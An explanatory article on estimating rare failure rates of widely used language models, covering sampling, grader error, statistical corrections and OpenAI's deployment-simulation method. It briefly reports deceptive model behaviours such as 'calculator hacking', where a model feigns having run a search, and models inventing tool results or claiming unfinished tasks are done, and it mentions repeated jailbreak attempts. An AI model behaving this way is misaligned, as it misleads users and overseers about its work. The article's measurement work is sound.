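# Finding rare errors and unexpected behaviours in language models that serve many uses at once

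## Why some failures appear only when a model is used widely

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its parameters, the numbers used to produce every reply. Companies build separate products on the same model for jobs such as drafting letters, correcting pupils' algebra, translating manuals and writing software. This makes some faults hard to find. A fault may be too rare or too faint for anyone who looks after a single product to notice, but it can still do a good deal of harm across billions of replies.

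### One model, many uses

Products built on the same model differ mostly in the text around the request. A tutoring service puts a standing instruction, known as a system prompt, before each pupil's question, and may add course notes. A coding tool gives the model the customer's files and a way to run programs. Some companies also train the model a little further on their own examples, which changes the shared parameters somewhat.

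Language models are put to many uses largely because they are expensive. Developers must reuse them to earn back what they spent, according to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of shared models by Bommasani and colleagues. At that time GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, already supported hundreds of applications. Uses now vary widely even within one product. For *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages into 53 categories of capability and found that, six months after signing up, people had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. More than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English.

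The same parameters produce all these replies, so a flaw in them is present in every use, whether or not it shows there. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that the defects of such a model "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream" (quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, 2025). Economists and computer scientists call the wider problem algorithmic monoculture, and Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their point, when many institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of separate decision-makers disappears. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same work as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and yet leave society worse off than a set of noisier, independent judges.

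Products that use the same language model tend to share errors, but those errors are not perfectly correlated, as they would be with a classifier that gives the same applicant the same score everywhere. A language model usually draws each reply partly at random, and it receives different surrounding text in each product. A flaw might spoil one reply in ten in a tutoring service and never surface in a coding tool. Changing supplier does not remove the problem of shared errors altogether. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that errors are also correlated across different models, more so among models from one company and among larger models.

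### Terms

A *use* is one setting in which somebody puts the model to work, such as a coding tool, a tutoring product, or one of the personalities in a chat product. *Production traffic* is the real requests that a released model receives and its responses to them, as opposed to a developer's test questions. The *failure rate* is the share of responses in a specified body of traffic that show a given failure. A *grader* is the person or, more often, the model that labels each response as showing that failure or not.

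The definition includes the words "in a stated body of traffic" because a rate measured in one body of traffic may not hold in another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of early 2026, the rate was 35.2 in 100,000. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything that other companies' software sends to the models directly. Their grader, itself a model, labelled only the last reply in each conversation. The rate therefore depends on that grader's labels and applies only to the traffic studied. It could be ten times as high, or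 zero, in the traffic they left out.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a failure has rate p and the model gives n responses. The expected number of failures is n × p. If the responses fail independently of one another, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, the results are these:

| Responses (n) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
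|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95.0% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

In the row for one million responses, the expected number of failures is one, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none, because (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 is very close to 1/e, or 0.368. At a billion responses, the chance of seeing none is less than 10^−400, and the number of failures will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100.

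Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets used before release typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would probably miss even calculator hacking, which is hundreds of times more common than a one-in-a-million failure. The expected number of cases is 0.35, and the chance of finding none is about 70%.

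For a real product, n changes over time. By mid-2025 ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, or some 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the figure. Shortly afterwards, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, the company put the daily total above 3 billion, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item citing CNBC. Weekly users have since passed 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg. Extrapolating from the 2025 rate of messages per user, the daily total is now around 5 billion. These message totals cover all the models ChatGPT runs, so each model's share is smaller.

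Williams and colleagues tested a method that replays past conversations through a new model. It is among the largest pre-release checks that any developer has described. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that, in the company's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at the older total of 3 billion messages a day, a failure at that limit would occur 15,000 times a day. Williams and colleagues also give the harder case of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has a little under a 10% chance of containing it.

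Which of the two formulas is more useful depends on the harm. The expected number is more useful for a wrong date or a clumsy translation, where a thousand cases in a billion may not be worth anyone's time. But even one case of working instructions for a chemical weapon may be too many, so the developer needs to know the chance of at least one. People who want such instructions also deliberately increase n by trying repeatedly. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, that fails thousands of times in testing but works after perhaps a million attempts.

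The formula assumes that every response has the same p, but some queries are far more likely than others to cause a failure. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability and compute the chance of at least one failure as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the queries. For a fixed list of queries, this result is always at least as high as the one from the simple formula with the average p, so the simple formula can underestimate the risk but not overestimate it.

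The simple formula's weaker assumption is that failures are independent. Suppose a search tool breaks down on one day in a hundred, and a certain failure occurs only on those days, in one response in 10,000. The failure's average rate is one in a million. With a million responses a day, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day. The true chance is about 1%, because the failures all occur on the bad days, about a hundred at a time. A test on an ordinary day would not find this failure, however many responses it covered.

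### Three patterns behind a low overall rate

An overall rate also conceals where the failures are. Take an imaginary model that gives a billion responses a day.

A failure can be rare in every use of a model. Suppose a model serves a thousand uses, each with a million responses a day, and in every use one response in a million contains an invented telephone number for an emergency service. Each use then produces about one such response a day, and none on more than a third of days. The people who run one product will take any case they hear of for an accident, but across all the uses there are about a thousand cases a day. This is a *rare failure* in the strict sense, because its rate is so low that a random sample of practical size from any use will probably contain no example. Finding it requires either examining very many responses or steering the search towards the queries most likely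 to cause it.

A failure can also be common in one small use and rare overall. Suppose a service for beekeepers accounts for 10,000 of the billion daily responses, and the model gets one in ten of them wrong. That again makes a thousand failures a day, or one in a million responses. A random sample of 100,000 responses from all traffic would include about one from the beekeepers, and it would probably be correct. Yet 100 responses from their service alone would contain about ten failures. It is therefore better to divide the traffic by use and sample each part than to enlarge the overall sample. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the company's models began mentioning goblins and one chat personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

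A failure can also be a slight shift in every use. Suppose that after an update the model agrees with a user's mistaken claim in 2.2% of responses, up from 2.0%. Someone who grades 1,000 responses in one use can expect 22 cases instead of 20, but chance alone moves such a count by four or five, so the shift would not stand out. If they pool 1,000 responses from each of a thousand uses, before and after the update, they can expect about 20,000 cases before and 22,000 after, a gap about ten times larger than chance would explain. At a billion responses a day, the shift adds two million cases a day, so it is not rare, even though it is hard to detect in any one use. Reading single responses more closely will not reveal it, because each of them could have come from the old version. Detecting it requires comparing the rates of the two versions. A *cross-use behaviour* is a pattern that is too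 weak or too scattered to stand out in one use, but that becomes detectable when someone compares or pools many uses.

A method that suits one pattern can be nearly useless for another. Splitting traffic by use reveals the beekeepers' problem but doesn't help find the invented telephone numbers, which are equally rare in every use. Pooling the traffic makes the slight shift easier to detect but hides the beekeepers' problem. Developers usually don't know which pattern is present, so they have to try several methods.

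Here, *emergent* behaviour is behaviour visible only when someone examines many uses together. Researchers also use the word for new abilities that appear as models grow, as Bommasani and colleagues did in 2021. The two senses are unrelated, and even a small, old model could show emergent behaviour in the sense used here. The beekeepers' failure is not emergent, because anyone who looked at their service alone would find it within an hour, though the difficulty is knowing to look there.

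### Gaps in rarely needed knowledge

Rare failures overlap with gaps in what a model has learned, and people sometimes confuse the two. Training text covers a few subjects many times and most subjects rarely. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe persistent failures on rarely covered material, including specialised, cultural and time-bound knowledge, and argue that common evaluation practices obscure these failures.

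A failure caused by a gap in the model's knowledge can be rare simply because few people ask the question. Suppose one request in a million concerns the dose of an obscure veterinary drug, and the model gets nine in ten of these wrong. The overall failure rate is 0.9 in a million, but anyone who tests that question will see the failure almost at once. By comparison, suppose one request in a hundred is a question about ordinary painkillers, which the model gets wrong once in 10,000 times. The overall rate is about the same, one in a million, but asking the question a few dozen times will almost certainly reveal nothing. The overall rate is how often the situation arises multiplied by how often the model fails in it, and a gap in knowledge makes only the second number large.

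Gaps in knowledge are one of several causes of rare failures. Calculator hacking, for example, has nothing to do with missing facts. Gaps are probably the easiest cause to test for, since a veterinarian can write the missing test questions. A gap does not cause a failure if the model replies that it lacks the information. As with the beekeepers, a gap that is rare across all traffic is a common fault in a product made for veterinarians.

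### The order of the work

The search for these failures roughly follows the stages of a model's life. Developers must first decide which responses to read and how far to trust the grader, because at very low failure rates the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real failures. Before release, they can replay real conversations through the new model and count what goes wrong. If a failure is too rare to appear in the replay, they can estimate its rate indirectly. A related technique uses a small test to forecast how bad the worst queries will be at full scale. Once the model is in service, developers search live traffic for failures that nobody has named, and compare different uses to trace a behaviour to its cause. They also receive complaints and incident reports from people the failures have already affected. How much these methods can establish about a model depends on which failures each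 one misses.

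## Choosing a sample and grading it when failures are rare

To measure a failure rate, a developer draws responses from production traffic, has a grader label each one and counts the failures. When failures are rare, a sample can contain none even if the model fails thousands of times a day. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable response in a thousand may also raise more than a hundred false alarms for every real failure.

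### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the developer grades n independent responses and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

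If a random sample of n outputs contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. If the sample contains one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

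If a developer grades 100,000 responses and finds no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 100,000, which is 30,000 failures a day at a billion responses a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developer would have to grade 3 billion responses, or three days of traffic, and find no failures.

The true rate may be far below the bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If ten uses have equal traffic and a sample of 300 responses from each contains no failures, the bound for each use is 1%. Averaging the ten bounds gives 1% overall, but pooling the 3,000 responses gives a bound of 0.1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to cautious bounds more generally. They recommend that analysts write down what they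 already have reason to believe about the rate, then update that belief with the sample.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much prior belief can contribute when assessing safety-critical software. A common requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the chance of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is one half when t equals t₀, so an observer who wants an even chance of 10^9 failure-free hours must first watch 10^9 hours without a failure, which takes over 100,000 years on a single machine.

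The same formula works for responses instead of hours. After 100,000 responses without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 100,000. A model that gives a billion responses a day produces that many in under nine seconds, and its chance of going a whole day without a failure is about one in 10,000.

An observer can start with a more favourable belief, perhaps because earlier versions of the product had a good record. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, and tests for only a thousand, must practically believe the product meets that requirement before testing begins. That is a lot to assume about a newly trained language model, even one whose predecessor behaved well.

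Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on how much failure-free operation a developer can feasibly observe. People had cited their earlier paper as if it set a fixed numerical limit. By 2011, faster computers had made long tests much easier to run, and the main doubt was about other things, for example whether one can trust the procedure that decides if each output is correct, which for a language model is the grader.

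### Sampling small uses

Most small uses, like the beekeepers' service, barely appear in a random sample of all traffic. Suppose a product for piano tuners has 0.01% of a model's traffic, and the model fails in 1% of its responses there. A random sample of 100,000 responses from all traffic will include about ten from this product, and the chance that at least one of them is a failure is about 10%. If the developer draws 300 responses from that product alone, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A random sample of all traffic would need about 3 million responses to reach the same chance.

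Stratified sampling makes use of this difference. The developer divides the traffic into groups, called strata, by product, language, conversation length or anything else the logs record. They then draw a chosen number of responses from each stratum and work out its failure rate. A small stratum can therefore make up a much larger share of the sample than of the traffic.

The overall failure rate needs reweighting because the sample no longer resembles the traffic. The reweighted rate is the sum of each stratum's failure rate multiplied by its share of traffic. Suppose the sample has 300 responses from the piano tuners, with three failures, and 99,700 from everything else, with none. The raw rate is 3 in 100,000. The failure rate for the piano tuners is 0.01 and their share of traffic is 0.0001, so the reweighted rate is one in a million, thirty times lower than the raw rate.

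*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives a real example from machine translations of Pali texts. The researchers scored 46,479 translated items for risk and drew a sample of 3,000 that overrepresented the riskier ones. A panel of language models found major errors in 207 of the sampled items, or 6.9%. Of those 207, 140 were among the 500 items in the riskiest stratum. When the researchers weighted each stratum by its size in the whole collection, the estimated error rate fell to 2.9%, less than half the raw figure, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 3.5%.

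Stratifying helps the developer find faults in small uses, but it does little to tighten the overall bound. In the piano tuners' case, the 99,700 clean responses from other uses are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 in those uses. The number of responses to grade also grows with the number of strata. Drawing 300 responses from each of a thousand uses means grading 300,000, and this reliably finds only faults that affect at least 1% of a use's responses. If a hundred of the uses had a fault at that 1% rate, about five of them would still yield a clean sample by chance. And a fault that appears only in, say, long conversations in Polish will stay hard to find if the developer has divided the traffic by product.

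If something already predicts which items are risky, the developer can use that prediction to choose the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing service, estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking its rules. The sampling problem is much the same for model responses. Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score, and the chance of drawing a post is proportional to its views multiplied by its score. The estimate then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post whose score made it ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that posts that look harmless can still be drawn. Importance sampling uses the same kind of reweighting to estimate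 rates too low to count directly.

Over a year of daily runs, this method raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by between 6 and 11 times, depending on the rule. But relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, Dobi and colleagues found that weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, while weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score did. With the fourth power, a violation with a low score enters the sample very rarely and carries a very large weight in the estimate when it does.

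The effective sample size measures how much precision is lost when weights are uneven. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one response has a weight of 91 and nine others have a weight of 1, the ten together count as about 1.2 equally weighted responses. With the fourth-power weighting, the 10,000 draws in the simulation counted as about 100.

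Repeated responses to one user also carry less information than independent ones. A user may ask the same question in several ways, or a mistake early in a conversation may affect every later turn. If each user contributes k responses and the correlation between two responses to the same user is r, the effective sample size is roughly n/(1 + (k − 1) × r). With 100,000 responses from 5,000 users, 20 from each, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the effective sample size to about 21,000. If all of a user's responses always succeed or fail together, it falls to 5,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate from a sample with no failures rises from 3 to 60 in 100,000.

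The developer can avoid this by drawing one response per user, but then has to give heavier users more weight because they account for more of the traffic. Alternatively, the developer can keep all the responses and treat each user as a unit when calculating the confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers instead of users. It had 65,704 pairs of items for a model to label as similar or not, but they came from the reviews of only 82 papers. The researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement 10,000 times, and each time recalculated the result from all the pairs belonging to those papers. The spread of the 10,000 results gave the confidence interval.

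### False alarms and missed failures

All of this assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound responses that it flags. For example, a failure might occur in 1 in 100,000 responses, and the grader might have 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Ten million responses would then contain about 100 real failures. The grader would flag about 90 of them, along with about 10,000 sound responses. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, and the measured failure rate would be about 101 in 100,000 instead of 1.

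With the same grader and other failure rates, the results are these:

| True failures per 100,000 | Flags per 100,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 90% |
| 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 10 | 109 | 8% |
| 1 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.09% |

In the top row, the false alarms and missed failures happen to cancel out, so the measured rate looks right. In the lower rows, the measured rate barely changes as the true rate falls. If a developer cut failures a hundredfold, from 10 per 100,000 to 0.1, the number of flags would fall only from 109 to 100.

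Dobi and colleagues concluded that when violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than sensitivity. When they adjust the instructions for Pinterest's model grader, they therefore try to reduce false alarms first, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested language models that look for faulty references in scientific papers, found a similar problem with false alarms. If 2% of references are faulty, only 4% of the flags raised by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are correct. Even the best tool tested would raise four or five false alarms for each faulty reference it caught when 1% to 2% of references are faulty.

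For half of a grader's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate has to be about as low as the failure rate. That is hard to achieve and hard to prove. By the rule of three, showing that a grader wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 sound responses requires testing it on 300,000 responses that people have confirmed as sound and getting no false flags.

Missed failures, by contrast, make a bad product look reliable. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, people who read the full transcripts confirmed 23 defects, such as mishandled order confirmations. The automatic pass/fail check had failed none of the 100 conversations.

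In 125 of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described trouble with confirmations or the shopping cart. But its scoring scheme had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only when the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Neither more sampling nor a more capable grader would have helped unless someone also changed the categories and connected them to the check.

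Low sensitivity also raises the upper bound given by the rule of three. If a grader with sensitivity s flags nothing in n responses, the bound is about 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. At 20% sensitivity, if the grader flags nothing in 100,000 responses, the failure rate could still be as high as 15 in 100,000, or 150,000 failures a day at a billion responses a day.

### Correcting the measured rate

If one knows how often a grader errs, one can try to remove the effect by calculation. The flags come from real failures that the grader catches and sound responses that it misjudges, so

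measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates, and notes that the grader must do better than random guessing. In the example above, the measured rate is 0.00100899. Subtracting 0.001 and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate, 1 in 100,000.

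The developer has to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, which contains responses labelled by both people and the grader. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derived a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of this set. They simulated a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

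Those simulations varied the accuracy in steps of five percentage points. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either makes the result badly wrong. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.1% but the estimate from the calibration set is 0.09%, the corrected failure rate is 12 in 100,000, twelve times the true rate. If the estimate is 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative.

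The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use shows where the uncertainty comes from. Written for failures, it is

variance = [M(1 − M)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/a + θ² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)².

Here M is the measured rate, θ the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The developer has graded n responses, and the calibration set contains a sound responses and b failures. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the chance error in the result.

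With ten million graded responses, the first term alone gives a standard error of 1.1 failures per 100,000, which is more than the failure rate itself. The number of false flags varies by about 100 between samples, and there are only 90 correct flags. The second term is much larger. A calibration set with 10,000 sound responses contributes a standard error of 35 per 100,000, and reducing that to 0.5 would take about 50 million hand-labelled responses. The third term hardly matters, even if the calibration set contains only 100 failures.

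Actual calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the same correction with 70 examples of one label and 94 of the other. That was adequate for its purpose, but even if a grader made no mistakes on 94 sound responses, its false-positive rate could still be 3%.

The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a grader's quality by Youden's J, its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/J². In Fiedler's tests on mathematics and biology questions, the graders' J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. A mediocre grader can leave the corrected rate very uncertain even when the behaviour is common. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon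 Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails that AI agents wrote in a simulated marketplace, and one stage of its grading had 57.1% sensitivity and a 2.3% false-positive rate. The corrected rate was 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%. When failures are rare, the correction can fail even with a good grader, as it does in the worked example, where J is 0.899.

Comparing two versions of a model can require calibrating the grader separately for each, because it may treat their responses differently. If its false-positive rate is 0.100% on the old version and 0.101% on the new one, and the old version's calibration is used for both, a failure with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 in both versions will appear to have doubled. Fiedler found this problem on biology questions, where one grader's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. With a shared calibration, a comparison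 ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

The grader's false-positive rate can also differ between uses. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the calibration set and the traffic have different failure rates, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. That is doubtful if the calibration set consists of ordinary chat and the traffic includes computer code. Dobi and colleagues guard against this by sampling their human-checked items the same way as the rest. They publish the uncorrected figure while the grader's errors are small, and apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also treat any sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until they have graded the same posts again and sent the most influential ones to experts.

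A model grader may not be worth using in the estimate at all. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to calibrate a grader with using the same number to label the test responses directly. The grader's advantage is greatest when about half of the responses are correct. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, none of the seven graders they tested beat direct human labelling, though one did on an easier benchmark. The comparison is far less favourable to the grader when failures are rare. If people label 10,000 responses from the traffic and count the failures, the standard error is about 3 per 100,000, compared with 35 per 100,000 if they use the same number of labels to measure the grader's false-positive rate. Both errors are too large to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

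### Reviewing the flagged responses

People can use their time much better by checking the responses the grader flags. The worked example has about 10,090 flags. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 90 and reject the rest. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity and by ten million gives a rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of only about 0.1 per 100,000, about 300 times smaller than in the calibration example. Reviewers remove the actual false alarms, whereas the formula can only subtract the expected number. At a minute per response, the work takes about 170 hours.

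Human review can change a result greatly even when the failure is fairly common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used language models to look for signs of substance misuse in British police incident logs. The models found some evidence in 12.8% of cases, but human review and statistical correction lowered the estimate to 5.0%. Only one reviewer did the checking, and the researchers did not formally test whether others would agree.

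If there are too many flags to check, the developer can review a random portion. A thousand of the 10,090 flags would contain about nine real failures, enough for a rough estimate. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) uses a similar method for rare themes in collections of text. The researchers use a random sample to estimate how often the model flags a theme, then check additional flagged passages to estimate what share of the flags are valid. Multiplying the two gives the rate of valid flags.

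A second model can do the reviewing more cheaply, but its mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the first model's. Littlewood and Strigini explained why in their discussion of separately written programs that do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too. The false alarms that reach the second model are all sound responses that the first wrongly flagged. If the two models had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, the second would confirm 81 of the 90 real failures and only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If it instead wrongly confirms a fifth of the false alarms, 2,000 remain beside the 81 real failures, and only 4% of the surviving flags are correct.

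Choosing a reviewer from another company may reduce this overlap, although errors also correlate across companies, and a different model makes its own mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) examined reviews in which one model checks another's work, and attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) to the reviewer's own training. This share is approximate because the researchers sorted the false alarms by keyword and did not validate the sorting. In most of the 187, the reviewer said that a feature or tool did not exist, possibly because its training data did not cover it. A reviewer that is older than the model under test seems especially likely to make this mistake.

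Human reviewers also need low error rates. If they wrongly confirm just 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they add 100 false failures to the 90 real ones. They also never see the ten failures that the grader missed. Those ten are among almost ten million unflagged responses, about one in a million, so checking a sample of unflagged responses will not find them. A developer therefore has to estimate the grader's sensitivity using failures collected in some other way. These tend to be familiar kinds of failure, and the grader may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

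### Mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT conversations show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
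| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, pointed out that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% meant over a million people a week. By the same arithmetic, 0.07% was about 560,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding their figures would count some people more than once.

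These are rates of difficult situations, not of model failures. Failures are rarer still, because the model responds badly in only some of these situations. If it mishandled one in twenty of the messages that suggest psychosis or mania, the failure rate across all traffic would be 5 in a million. OpenAI reported that an update cut undesirable responses in the three areas by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish the underlying failure rates in production traffic.

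OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the estimates considerably. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimated that one in 10,000 messages suggests psychosis or mania. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce that estimate even if there were no such messages. OpenAI said it tolerates some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, but it did not report the detector's error rates or any correction for them.

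False alarms inflate the estimated share of users more than the estimated share of messages. ChatGPT's 2025 totals imply roughly 30 messages per user per week. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user. False alarms would then make up a tenth of the 0.01% estimate for messages involving psychosis or mania. But about 0.03% of users would receive at least one false flag in a week, which is over two fifths of the 0.07% estimate for users. The two estimates also suggest that flagged messages cluster heavily, at about four per flagged user, so a random sample of them contains fewer separate cases than messages.

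Experts sometimes disagree about how to grade a response. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses to serious mental-health situations, and different clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary traffic, since these conversations were difficult. But when experts disagree this often, a grader's measured error rate depends partly on which expert's ratings are treated as correct.

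Because real emergencies are so rare in its traffic, OpenAI also tests models on conversations selected because they are likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, its automated grader rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's responses as compliant with the company's guidelines, up from 27% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. Developers can't reweight the results to estimate the average rate, as they could with a stratified sample, because nobody knows how likely each conversation was to be selected. To estimate how often a new model will fail in ordinary use, a developer has to test it on conversations drawn from ordinary use.

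## Replaying real conversations through a model before release

An unreleased model has no production traffic to sample, but its developer can give it recorded messages that people sent to the previous model. OpenAI does this and calls it deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tested how well the results match the failure rates that OpenAI measures after release.

### The procedure

Deployment simulation has five steps:

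1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from the current model's recent traffic. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest. What remains is a *conversation prefix*.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
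4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for that failure.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's production traffic and compares the rates with the forecasts.

Hand-written tests cover only the situations their writers thought of. In a replay, the situations come from real users, so coverage depends mainly on how many conversations the developer replays and how sensitive the audit is. Replaying an old question can also reveal a fault in the new model that the old model didn't have.

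Freezing the graders in advance stops the researchers from adjusting them to fit the outcome. But the graders make the same mistakes before and after release, so false alarms can inflate the forecast rate and the measured rate equally. If the two rates agree, that is evidence that the replay resembles production, but both can still be wrong.

### Forecasts for three releases

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four OpenAI models released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they reply. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 concerned disallowed content, such as hate speech or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool or claiming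 to have finished a task.

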